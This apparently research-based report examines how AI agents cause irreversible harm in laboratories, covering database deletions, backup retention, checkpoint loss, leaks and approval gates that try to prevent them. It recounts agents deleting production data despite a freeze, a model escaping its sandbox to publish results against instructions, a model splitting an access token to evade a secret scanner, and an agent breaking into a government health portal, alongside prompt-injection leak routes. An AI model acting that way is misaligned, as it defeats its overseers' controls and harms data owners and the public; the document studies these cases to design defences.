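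Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Besides the backups customers set up, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case it loses hardware or a whole data centre. The agent's request had made the backups look unavailable to the customer, so Crane spent a weekend rebuilding records that still existed.

Another customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same kind of request on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and didn't mention disaster backups. The same command at Railway, eleven days apart, thus led to opposite answers about whether recovery was possible.

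Based on the information available beforehand, the agent's request belonged in R4, Waghmare and Sufi's class for irreversible actions. With hindsight it was R3, because recovery was possible but needed another company's help. Either way, it should have required a person's approval. PocketOS lost a weekend instead of three months of records because Railway recovered the data, but that depended on getting the chief executive's attention. A laboratory shouldn't lower an action's tier because a supplier might be able to help, unless the supplier has committed to a recovery time and the laboratory has tested the procedure.

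A supplier's protection may also cover less than customers expect. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway for the same help. A reply on Railway's support forum explained that the PocketOS safeguard applied to deleted volumes, but this customer had lost data to a command inside the database, and the volume was intact. Suppliers can also fail altogether. *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (The Pragmatic Engineer, 2024) reports that an Australian fund would have lost everything it stored with Google Cloud without a backup at another company. Google's copies in other regions didn't prevent the loss. In May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's own account and took its infrastructure offline.

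PocketOS wasn't the first such case. Fortune (2025) reported in July that an agent made by Replit had wiped a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, although its user had declared a freeze on all changes. Newer agents may be more careful. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated ten destructive incidents, including Replit's, and ran OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code on them without supervision. In the Replit scenario, both agents asked for permission. Across nine of the ten scenarios, neither agent caused any harm in its 27 sessions. In the tenth, which used placeholders instead of real files, both made the harmful deletion every time. Zero failures in 27 sessions is encouraging, but it would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 10 per cent even if the sessions were independent.

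### Kyoto University's lost research files

People can cause much larger losses without an agent. According to Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021), a backup program deleted about 34 million files from the university's supercomputer between 14 and 16 December 2021. The files totaled about 77 terabytes and belonged to 14 research groups. Backups couldn't restore the data for four of the groups.

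The Stack reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplied the system, accepted full responsibility and traced the loss to a change in the backup script. The script included a command to delete log files more than ten days old. HPE renamed a variable to make the script easier to read, then installed the new version while the old one was still running. The system loaded the new text partway through, which left some variables undefined, so the command deleted files from the researchers' main storage area instead of the log folder.

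A reviewer would probably have approved this command, because deleting old logs is routine and the danger came from a variable that was empty only when the script ran. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) identifies the same weakness in approval rules for agents. A rule can require approval for an exact command, but it can't be used to determine which files the command will delete. A better request would list the files and the location of another copy of each.

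The deletion at Kyoto took about 43 hours, at an average of almost 220 files a second. If the rate was steady, an alarm that stopped the program after one hour would have saved about 98 per cent of the files. A limit on deletions would therefore have helped more than a reviewer. At PocketOS, the single request finished in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to respond to an alarm, so only a check before the request or a separate copy could have protected the data.

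Before the incident, each of the university's backup runs immediately removed from the copy any file that had disappeared from the original, so a mistaken deletion could spread to the backup. Afterward, according to Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems*, the university began keeping deleted files in the backup for about a week, if space allowed. It also replaced the faulty step with a method that doesn't delete anything, and advised researchers to keep their own copies of important files on another system.

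### How long a clean copy lasts

A backup helps only if it dates from before the mistake, and laboratories delete old backups to save space. Suppose a training run saves a checkpoint every *h* hours and keeps the last *k*. An agent then adds corrupted examples to the training data, which affect every later checkpoint. If the newest clean checkpoint is *u* hours old at that point, where *u* is between 0 and *h*, the system deletes it *kh* − *u* hours later, when it saves the *k*th new checkpoint. The last clean copy therefore disappears between (*k* − 1)*h* and *kh* hours after the mistake.

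If a system saves a checkpoint every 4 hours and keeps the last 5, it is guaranteed to have a clean checkpoint, saved before the fault, for 16 hours after the fault occurs. After 20 hours, none remains. If a researcher notices the fault after 30 hours, all five checkpoints contain its effects. The system would have to keep nine checkpoints to guarantee a clean one at that point, since (9 − 1) × 4 = 32 hours, which is more than 30.

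Spacing out the older copies can make the window longer without using as much storage. Railway offers three backup schedules, and the same reasoning gives the window for each:

| Backup made every | Kept for | Clean copy certain for | No clean copy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6 days | 5 days | 6 days |
| 7 days | 27 days | 20 days | 27 days |
| 30 days | 89 days | 59 days | 89 days |

A customer who uses all three schedules has at most 13 copies at a time and is sure of a clean one for almost two months. But the clean copy may be up to 30 days older than the fault, so restoring it could lose a month of good work.

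In 2026, mycal2, a Railway customer whose production database was empty, asked Railway to restore a backup from April (*Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*). Staff first said that the April backups were intact. Days later they found that someone or something had deleted the rows before the oldest backup was made, so every backup was of an empty database. Railway eventually rebuilt most of the records from traces of the deleted data on the disk, but some large fields could not be recovered. Restoring one backup to a test database every month would have revealed the problem much sooner.

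Overwriting can be harder to notice than deletion. A program that needs a deleted checkpoint will stop with an error, but if an agent has overwritten the checkpoint, the program will find a file with the right name and keep running. *YOLO Your Files* includes cases in which agents replaced real content with generated data that might look normal for weeks. Automated checks don't always catch this. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, a placeholder passed the user's own test because its checksum, a short code for comparing files, was correct, and neither agent detected it.

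An action is therefore reversible in practice only if someone is likely to notice a mistake and begin the recovery before the last clean copy disappears. If a laboratory takes more than 20 hours to notice three in ten of its data faults, the schedule of five checkpoints would leave no clean copy in those cases. The laboratory could keep more checkpoints or look for faults earlier. It could also keep each old checkpoint until a newer one has passed an evaluation, so that old checkpoints are kept for longer when testing falls behind.

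### Remaking a lost checkpoint

If no usable copy is left, the laboratory has to train the model again. For a run that took 512 GPUs 72 hours, at an illustrative $2.50 per GPU-hour, repeating it would cost 512 × 72 × $2.50 = $92,160, about 41 times the break-even loss of $2,222 in the earlier review example. It would also occupy the GPUs for another three days. If a good checkpoint from four hours before the end still exists, the cost falls to 512 × 4 × $2.50 = $5,120.

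Retraining may not produce the same model. Training starts with random weights and presents the examples in a random order. Researchers can get the same starting weights and order by reusing the seed, a number that determines a program's random choices. But GPUs do many additions in parallel, and their order can vary from run to run. Because computers round numbers as they calculate, a different order can give a slightly different total. Each difference changes the next set of weights, and the differences can grow.

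*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports short tests in which two runs with the same base model and seed had identical losses (a measure of the model's error) for two steps and different ones from the third. The researchers also trained a model with 150 million weights twice, using the same seed, code and settings. By their measure, the two results were 1.12 apart, compared with 1.41 for runs with different seeds, so reusing the seed removed only about a fifth of the difference. When they tried to reproduce a model that another organisation had released, they couldn't match its GPU type or exact software versions. A laboratory that has upgraded its cluster would have the same difficulty reproducing its own old checkpoints.

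Saving more of the training state helps a run resume but doesn't guarantee an identical result. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) saved the state of every random-number generator and restored it when resuming one type of training. But it didn't force GPU calculations to be repeatable, and it warns that a new run on another system may not produce identical weights.

How much a lost checkpoint matters depends on what the researchers were studying. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes. Training was generally very consistent across runs, though a few were outliers. A replacement model would therefore probably be good enough for studying how such models usually learn. The largest model tested had 410 million weights, so the result may not hold for much bigger models.

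A study of one model's peculiarities is more vulnerable to the loss of checkpoints. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four small models trained with different seeds had strikingly similar large-scale internal structure. But one stage in the development of a particular structure appeared in only two of the four. If someone had deleted the checkpoints of the model where the researchers first observed that stage, a new run might not have shown it. The researchers examined the other three models less closely and don't know why the models differed.

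Keeping the weights avoids this problem. In *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of AI tutors, the researchers hadn't fixed the random seed, so nobody can repeat their training exactly. But they released the trained weights, which reproduce every analysis in the paper. Without those weights, a new training run would probably still show the main failure, which occurred in every case at every setting, but it couldn't confirm the small differences between settings, which may have been due to chance.

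An AI laboratory's most serious loss might be the only checkpoint of a model that deceived its testers. Retraining could produce a model that never deceives them, and the laboratory wouldn't know whether it had fixed the cause or only lost the example. A checkpoint that people are studying for its own sake should therefore be in the highest tier, even if training another would be cheap.

### Keeping deleted and overwritten data recoverable

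A laboratory can often move a deletion or an overwrite to a lower tier by changing how it stores data. The costs below assume storage at $20 per terabyte per month and one terabyte per checkpoint.

Copying a checkpoint before an agent overwrites it and keeping the copy for a week costs about $5. If 2 per cent of overwrites are mistakes and each mistake would otherwise cost $92,160, the copy avoids an expected loss of about $1,843, provided that someone notices the mistake within the week. At 200 overwrites a day, a week's copies would fill 1,400 terabytes and cost $28,000 a month to store, while reviewing every overwrite at $40 each would cost $240,000 a month.

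Waghmare and Sufi require anyone who relies on capture to state what the system saves, how to restore it and how long the copy will last. They also simulated capture on past agent runs. Of 59 recorded additions to files, 15 met their conditions for capture, and all 15 copies restored exactly. One of the 15 additions came from an ordinary run, and the other 14 came from runs in which an attacker had planted instructions in what the agent read. Capture would therefore have avoided one unnecessary approval request but removed 14 chances for a person to notice an attack. A laboratory that lets captured actions run without approval should still look for signs of manipulation.

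With soft deletion, the system hides the data at once but erases it only after a waiting period. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, and after the PocketOS incident it extended the delay to deletions made through its API. A safeguard has to cover every route an agent could take. Forty-eight hours may also be too short, since data that an agent deletes at 5 p.m. on a Friday would be gone by 5 p.m. on Sunday, before most researchers return to work. Soft deletion costs as much as storing the data for the waiting period, and it frees no space until that period ends, so it can't help an agent that needs to clear a full disk immediately.

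Versioning keeps earlier versions of a file or dataset when someone changes it. It is cheap if most of the content stays the same. Railway, for example, charges only for the data unique to each snapshot. If 1 per cent of a ten-terabyte dataset changes each day, 30 days of changes add about three terabytes, or $60 a month, while 30 full copies would add 300 terabytes and cost $6,000. Versioning saves much less on checkpoints, because training changes nearly all of the weights between one checkpoint and the next. Earlier versions need to be stored where the agent can't delete them, or it may delete them along with the current one.

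Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. It suits human labels, incident logs and the final checkpoints of published studies, and it protects them even from an agent that finds an administrator's token. The laboratory has to pay for the space until that date, even if it saved the wrong file. Ten terabytes for five years would cost $12,000 at the assumed price. Storing every intermediate dataset this way would be wasteful.

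All four methods work better as defaults, because people often don't know in advance which data will matter. People who ordered a project from the University of Michigan's *Container Service* used to choose whether to have it backed up. In July 2026 the service began backing up every project, partly because of the needs of prototype applications.

### When the data must really be gone

A laboratory must sometimes destroy data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". A commercial licence may require a laboratory to destroy a dataset when the contract ends. In such cases a hidden copy is a breach, and the storage methods that make mistakes recoverable make it harder to comply. With the 89-day backup schedule, a person's record could remain in the backups for almost three months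 after the laboratory removed it from the live dataset.

When data must be deleted by a legal or contractual deadline, an approval gate has to guard against both destroying the wrong data and failing to destroy the right data in time. One solution is to hide the records immediately, so that no new work can use them, and have a person check the list before a fixed date for final erasure. That date must fall before the deadline, and the erasure belongs in the highest approval tier because it is meant to be irreversible.

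Backups make it harder to delete a person's data, since removing one record from dozens of old copies is slow and write-once storage doesn't allow it. A laboratory can instead encrypt each person's data with a separate key and keep the keys elsewhere. Destroying a key makes every copy of that person's data unreadable, as long as nobody has kept a copy of the key or an unencrypted version of the data. Without this encryption, the laboratory must keep a list of deletions and repeat them whenever it restores an old backup. Otherwise, the restored dataset will include people who asked to be removed.

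A model may have memorised parts of its training data, and erasing the dataset doesn't change the model's weights. If the law or the licence also requires the laboratory to remove what the model learned, the laboratory may have to delete the checkpoint and its backups, then train a replacement without the data. Researchers studying the original model would then lose it.

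## Disclosures outside the organisation

Backups let a laboratory recover a deleted file, whereas copies held by outsiders make a disclosure harder to undo. If an agent posts a private file on a public website, the laboratory can take the post down within minutes, but it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded or make readers forget what they read. It usually can't find out who those people are.

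Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4, their class for irreversible actions, even if the sender can delete the stored message. They treat incidental notifications more leniently. If an agent edits a shared document and the software automatically emails an outside collaborator about the change, they give the action the class of the edit, which may be easy to undo. They accept that a reviewer might choose a higher class. That seems right if the email quotes the new text, because the collaborator has then received it, whatever triggered the message.

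### A result that OpenAI could not take back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a disclosure whose spread is unusually easy to trace. The company was testing an internal model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to lower the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to submit results to a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

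The model was running in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have blocked outside access. It spent an hour finding a vulnerability, got out and published the method, which it called PowerCool. Earlier models had given up on the submission when the sandbox stopped them.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record submissions, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same benchmark.

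A faster way to train a tiny model isn't dangerous, and the other participants benefited from it. OpenAI lost only the choice of whether and when to publish. The escape from the sandbox was more worrying than what the agent disclosed, since the same hour of work could have released something much more sensitive.

A laboratory can sometimes make leaked information useless, for example by changing a stolen password, but someone may use the information first. OpenAI describes a cyber evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible. Revoking the token would have prevented this only if the owner had done so before GPT-5.6 Sol used it, so revocation compensates for a leak rather than restoring the situation before it.

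### Content, audience and use

Irreversibility alone is a poor guide to how much a disclosure matters. An agent that types an error message into a search engine can't take it back, and neither can an agent that publishes the weights of the laboratory's best model. The worse-score rule described earlier, which uses the higher of the irreversibility and blast-radius scores, would give both actions 1.0 and make both wait for approval. An agent that looked up 50 error messages a day would send its reviewer 50 approval requests, and the reviewer would soon stop reading them. Waghmare and Sufi's registry avoids this by labelling an ordinary web fetch R0, or no effect. That label can understate the effect of a fetch, because the address of a web page may contain private text.

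Whether a disclosure needs approval should depend on what the information is, who would receive it and what they could do with it. The content determines whether disclosure could cause any harm. An error message from a public program reveals almost nothing, but one that includes a patient's name could do real harm.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may "cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Some of his categories depend on who receives the information, since a fact that is harmless for a colleague to know may strengthen an enemy or a competitor. Others depend on what the recipient needs in order to act. A "data hazard" comes from detailed information, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, while an "idea hazard" comes from a general idea that a skilled person can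 develop without further details. Bostrom also describes "attention hazards", in which pointing to something already public creates a risk by telling people where to look.

These categories help explain why removing the details doesn't always make a disclosure safe. PowerCool was mainly an idea, and an experienced participant could probably have rebuilt it from a short description. Model weights are almost entirely data, so a description of a model is a poor substitute for the file. Search queries can draw attention. If an agent looks up the same obscure technique 200 times, the search company can infer what the laboratory is working on, even if every page the agent reads is public.

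The review rule compares a review's cost with the loss it is likely to prevent, so its result can depend on who receives the information. Suppose a competitor could use an unpublished method to cost the laboratory $50,000. If an agent mistakenly emails the method to a collaborator who has a 1 per cent chance of passing it on, the expected loss is $500, below the earlier break-even of $2,222. If the agent posts the method publicly, the competitor will almost certainly see it, and the expected loss is close to $50,000. The laboratory can't recall the information in either case, but only the public post justifies a $40 review.

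### Six disclosures and what can be repaired

The table applies these questions to six disclosures that a research agent might make.

| Disclosure | Who receives it | What a recipient can do | What can be repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query to an outside service | The company that runs the service | Learn what the laboratory is working on | The company may agree to delete its records |
| Code snippet on a public site | Anyone | Reuse the code or exploit a secret in it | The laboratory can change a leaked password |
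| Email to a collaborator | One known person | Use the information or forward it | The collaborator can delete it and agree not to use it |
| Preprint | Anyone | Build on the result or copy the method | A correction can reach some of the people misled by an error |
| Security flaw | The software's owner, or everyone | Fix the flaw or attack through it | An update protects the systems that install it |
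| Model weights | Anyone who obtains the file | Run, modify and copy the model | Almost nothing |

Most queries to outside services can run without approval if a program first removes names, passwords and unpublished results. But if an agent pastes a whole private file into another company's language model and asks for a summary, the query discloses the entire file. It should follow the same approval rules as any other transfer of that file.

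The length of a code snippet is a poor guide to the risk of sharing it. Ten lines that sort a list are harmless, but a single line could expose a whole storage system if it contains a working password. Changing the password fixes most of that problem, but there is no equivalent fix if the snippet reveals an unpublished training method.

**Emails.** An email to a collaborator is often the easiest of the six to repair, because the laboratory knows whom to ask to delete it. The laboratory still has to trust the collaborator to do so, but with a confidentiality agreement made beforehand it doesn't have to rely on goodwill alone.

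**Preprints.** An error in a preprint is much easier to fix than a disclosure of private information. If an agent reports the wrong score, a new version can give the right one, though some readers will never see it. Withdrawing a preprint that reveals a method the laboratory wanted to keep private may only draw more attention to the method, and preprint servers commonly keep earlier versions available after a withdrawal.

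A report of a security flaw can be useful or dangerous, depending on who receives it. If an agent reports the flaw privately to the software's owner, the owner can fix it before attackers learn of it. Publishing the same report lets attackers start working on an attack immediately, and they can still target systems that haven't installed the owner's update after its release.

Someone with a model's weights and suitable computers can run the model without the laboratory's monitoring and train it further to weaken its safeguards. The laboratory can shut down its own service but not other people's copies. Releasing the weights of a capable private model therefore belongs in the highest tier, however confident the agent is that someone has authorised it.

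Notifying someone after any of these disclosures is usually too late, as it was for the public snippet under the grid. It can still help when a quick response would limit the damage, for example changing a password or asking a collaborator to delete an email.

### The destination of a file

In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, failed, and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode, the company's automated gate, blocked this and asked the user what to do next. Anthropic's incident log contains a similar case, in which an agent wrote a command to post a script on GitHub's Gist service to share it for debugging. Anthropic explains that the user might have considered the script confidential.

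Both agents seem to have been looking for a convenient place to put a file. An internal drive and a public site may serve that purpose equally well, so an agent that considers only its task can overlook that the public site is open to outsiders. Anthropic gives few details of either case, but the cases show how a leak could begin during ordinary work.

A gate can catch such mistakes by checking the destination as well as the command. Auto mode lets an organisation list the web domains, storage areas and code repositories that it considers internal. By default, auto mode treats only the repository the agent is working in as trusted. Before an agent sends code elsewhere, auto mode also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same command can be routine or a leak depending on the destination.

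Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve a transfer of code or secrets that it recognises as a leak, although it missed 5.7 per cent of synthetic leaks in one of the company's tests. Users who want to send the material have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This is a sensible default for a team that seldom publishes. A laboratory that shares code with partners every day would need to keep its list of trusted destinations up to date, or its staff would get used to switching the check off.

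Scanning outgoing text for secrets is a weaker safeguard on its own, because agents may leak secrets deliberately or in disguised form. When OpenAI's long-running model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, a scanner blocked a command because it contained an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. Its stated purpose was to get round the scanner.

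### The Medicare portal

An agent can also cause a disclosure by reading information that belongs to someone else. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without a public model's usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian institute, then turned to the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time.

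OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible, that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), the agent also copied health statistics that weren't public. In a statement quoted by Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Infobae reports that the government believes no personal data was involved.

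The test file is the only change to the server that OpenAI reported, and it could easily be deleted. Comparing the server's files before and after would then suggest a complete recovery, although an outside company's agent had read the internal files and copied the statistics. The direct harm was probably small because the statistics were aggregated. If the files had contained patients' medical histories, those patients would have permanently lost their privacy even though the agent had changed no records.

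A gate that allows every read would therefore miss this kind of harm. The gate should also check whose data the agent is reading and whether the owner has made it available. A good point to stop the agent would have been when the first institute declined to provide non-public data and the agent began looking for another way to get it.

### Two permitted steps that make a leak

An agent with permission to read private data and separate permission to use the web can leak that data. Suppose the agent reads a file of unpublished scores, then opens a web page whose address ends with those scores. The agent has only requested a page, but whoever runs the website can read the scores in the server's log.

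An attacker can cause this by hiding instructions in a document that the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. A gate that checks each action separately allows the agent to read the file and visit the page because each action is permitted on its own.

In Waghmare and Sufi's software, once an agent has read data during a session, any action that could send information out becomes R4 unless every destination is on an approved list. They tested this rule on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from AgentDojo, which tests agents against planted instructions, and tau-squared-bench, which simulates customer service. Of these runs, 949 contained attackers' instructions and the other 1,209 were harmless.

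The attackers achieved their goal in 47 runs. In 29 of those, Waghmare and Sufi could link the success to a particular action, so they checked which rules would have required approval for that action.

| Rule | Attack actions stopped, of 29 | Approval points in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Separate reading from writing | 18 | 1,895 |
| Track the session | 29 | 1,904 |
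| Track the session, but count web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |
| Put every web visit in R4 | 29 | 1,911 |

An approval point is an action for which the rule would have required a person's approval. The session rule stopped 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule, but it added nine approval points across all the harmless runs, an increase of about 0.5 per cent.

The whole improvement depends on how the rule treats web reading. All 11 extra cases disappeared when Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reads. An earlier version of their analysis, which put every web visit in R4 regardless of what the agent had already read, also stopped all 29 actions. Compared with that version, the session rule saved only seven approval points and stopped no additional attacks. The replay is therefore good evidence that a gate should treat opening a web page as a possible leak,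 but much weaker evidence that tracking the agent's earlier steps helps.

The perfect score also leaves out 18 successful attacks that Waghmare and Sufi couldn't trace to one action. Nobody was asked for approval in these recordings, so a person might have approved some of the 29 dangerous actions. The replay kept counting after each point where a real refusal might have changed what the agent did next.

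The number of added approvals could be much higher for research agents. Putting every web visit in R4 rather than counting it as an ordinary read added just 20 approval points to the harmless runs, so those runs probably involved little web use. A research agent might read a private dataset in its first minute and then look up 40 web pages. The session rule would stop it 40 times, or five times if 35 of the pages were on approved documentation sites. But some sites host both documentation and public posts, so the laboratory might have to approve reading from a site without approving uploads to it.

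### Holding outbound actions until the task is checked

Another approach is to let the agent prepare messages but send them only after the whole task has been checked. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates a system failure. The agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message for the staff on duty. Each step is reasonable, but the message might include the key or something derived from it.

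Cordon makes the agent's file changes in a temporary copy and places outbound actions in an "outbox". It also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one, so a summary of a secret file still counts as derived from the secret, even if it lacks the exact words a text scanner would look for. Before anything leaves, Cordon checks the full chain of steps against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the organisation's policy. It then either applies the approved changes and sends the messages, asks a person about a particular action, or cancels the task's changes and messages.

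Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 risky workflows, including leaks of secrets, changes to sensitive files and mass deletions. An unprotected agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Checks based on existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only after the harm was done. Cordon stopped all 45. The comparison favours Cordon because the researchers built the workflows by combining nine types of existing defence with five risks that appear at the level of a whole task, which is the level Cordon checks. Cordon had little effect on ordinary work: on one standard benchmark the agent completed 90 per cent of tasks with it and 87.5 per cent without it, and on another the agent completed every task either way.

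When a person approved every risky action in the 45 workflows, the average task took 31.4 seconds, compared with 25.6 seconds for the unprotected agent. The published figures imply that about 12 or 13 of the 31.4 seconds were spent waiting for approval. Reading a preprint takes much longer than that, so the delay in a laboratory would depend almost entirely on its reviewers.

Staging works for emails, public posts and preprints, which an agent can finish and leave in the outbox. It doesn't work for queries to outside services, because the agent often needs the answer before it can continue. A week-long project would also have to be split into shorter tasks, because otherwise a message to a collaborator might wait until the project ends. Cordon can hold only actions that pass through it, so an agent that found another way onto the internet, as OpenAI's did during the speedrun, would bypass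 the outbox.

Until the outbox releases a message, a reviewer can read it in full, see where its contents came from and cancel it with almost no effort. After release, Cordon can avoid sending the same message twice and keep a record that helps people respond, but Chen and colleagues say it can't undo effects in the outside world. A leak that passes the check does as much harm as one the agent sends immediately. In the review rule, staging can raise *q*, the chance of catching a mistake, but it doesn't change the loss *L*.

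### The cost of withholding information

Keeping information private can harm people who need it now, even though it seems cautious because a laboratory can publish later. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, 29 days later. The vulnerability was still there when the agency's staff confirmed it on 15 September. Publishing the details in August would have helped attackers, but telling the agency privately would have let it start on a repair.

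OpenAI caused a further delay by writing to an address meant for tips from the public. Services Australia's security staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. Infobae reports that in November the Australian government accepted recommendations that include compulsory reporting of incidents in which AI models misbehave. By then OpenAI had introduced real-time alarms for unexpected internet activity during tests. It said these alarms had let it notify the state of New South Wales within 48 hours of another improper access.

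The review rule can account for the harm that delay does to outsiders if the laboratory includes their losses in the cost of a review. Suppose an agent finds a flaw in a widely used research program, and each day without a fix costs the program's users an average of $500. A one-day review costs $540, including $40 for the reviewer's time. A 29-day delay costs $14,500, not counting the reviewer's time. A prompt review followed by a private report to the program's owner is much better than a long silence, and safer than letting the agent publish the flaw. If nobody answers the agent's request to send that report, the request should go to a second reviewer the same day.

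Withholding ordinary results can also do harm. If an agent discovers that a popular public dataset contains the answers to a common test, other laboratories will keep publishing inflated scores until someone tells them. An approval rule based only on the laboratory's own losses will tend to delay such findings for too long, because the benefits of sharing them go mostly to outsiders. When a finding is both useful and sensitive, the laboratory may be able to publish its conclusion without the underlying data, or send the details only to people who can act on them. These measures have limits, because sometimes the conclusion is all that a skilled person needs to cause harm, a risk Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

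## Small steps, used-up test sets and wrong conclusions

Some actions do lasting harm to research even though the laboratory can restore every file and no information leaks out. An agent may use a test set too often, spoil data that others use to train models, delete a dataset a little at a time, or report a wrong result that colleagues believe. An approval gate that scores each action separately can let all of these through, because the harm comes from how people and programs use the results, or from many small actions adding up.

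### Used-up test sets

A held-out test set is informative only while nobody has used it to choose between models. Suppose an agent trains 200 models to answer yes-or-no questions, and all of them are guessing, with a true accuracy of 50 per cent. On a test of 1,000 questions, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The best of 200 independent scores is typically about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, so the best model will score about 54 per cent. If the agent reports only this model, it will report a four-point improvement that is entirely due to chance.

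A statistician can correct for this if the agent lists all 200 models before scoring any of them. The correction is much harder when each score influences what the agent builds next. For example, the agent might take the 100 or so models that scored above 50 per cent and let them vote on each question. Each did slightly better than chance on these questions, and voting combines their small advantages. The vote would get about 60 per cent of the same 1,000 questions right, but only 50 per cent of new ones.

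Rolling back files doesn't solve the problem, because deleting the scores doesn't undo the choices the agent made after seeing them. The laboratory can compensate by writing new questions, but as with replacement labels, researchers can't compare the new scores directly with earlier results.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to make a test set last longer. Their program, Thresholdout, stands between the researcher and the test set:

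1. The researcher submits a model, and the program calculates its score on both the training set and the test set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training score. The researcher learns only that the test score is close to it.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the test score with a small random error and deducts one from a budget, *B*.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

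The program also varies the threshold slightly at random. The budget limits only the looks that reveal overfitting, where a model does better on its training examples than on new ones. Other looks don't count against the budget because they disclose very little about the test set.

The guarantee applies if the test questions are independent samples of the kind of question the model will face later. With probability at least 1 − *β*, every answer is within *τ* of the model's true accuracy until the researcher has submitted *B* overfitted models. The test set must be large enough for this, and the simpler of two conditions in the proof works out at

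*n* ≥ 1,536 × *B* × ln(4*m*/*β*) / *τ*²

Here *n* is the number of test questions and *m* is the number of models. Because *m* appears only inside a logarithm, going from 200 models to 20,000 requires only about 48 per cent more questions. But the constant is so large that for 200 models, a budget of 10, a tolerance of five percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 59 million questions. Dwork and colleagues chose simple parameters over the tightest ones, and the method may work well with far fewer questions, but this proof does not guarantee that it will work for a laboratory that has 1,000.

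Their second method, SparseValidate, can give a guarantee for a test of that size because it answers only yes or no. Suppose an agent may ask up to 200 times whether a model got at least 576 of the 1,000 questions right, and the program stops after two yeses. On a fresh test set, a guessing model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of scoring that high. There are at most 20,101 possible sequences of answers with no more than two yeses, so reusing the test set raises the chance of a false yes on any one check to at most about 2 per cent. The answers are coarse, so the agent can't use this check to confirm an improvement from 50 to 54 per cent.

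Both methods work only if the agent has no other way to read the test set, so they need a gate on reading as well as on writing. Thresholdout also works poorly for models that have memorised their training examples. Such a model scores much higher on those examples than on the test set, so almost every look uses up some of the budget. The proof still holds if the laboratory replaces the training score with another estimate, such as the score on a separate practice set.

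For action 8, scoring a model on a held-out test set, the laboratory should therefore count how many earlier results have influenced the choice of models. It must keep one count per test set, not one per agent. If 200 agents score one model each and someone picks the best, its score is just as misleading as if one agent had scored all 200.

### Mistakes that descend

Suppose an agent adds 1,000 wrong examples to a shared training set on Monday. By Friday, two models have trained on it. One has generated 50,000 examples for training a third model, and the other is grading answers in an evaluation. Restoring the original dataset takes a minute, but it doesn't change the three models, the generated examples or the evaluation scores.

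Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, surveyed research on a similar problem in agents that learn by storing notes, rules and skills for later use. In one study they describe, SkillJack, attackers planted records that led an agent to write harmful skills. After the researchers deleted the planted records, 80 per cent of the attacks that worked through those skills still succeeded. Chen, Feng and colleagues conclude that a repair has to follow the whole chain of derivation instead of cleaning one storage location, but they found little evidence on how well anyone can do this.

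A rollback is therefore only as complete as the laboratory's list of descendants. If its logs record 90 per cent of the links from one item to the next, the chance that they record every link to a descendant three steps away is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. A search of the logs would miss more than a quarter of such descendants, unless another recorded path led to them.

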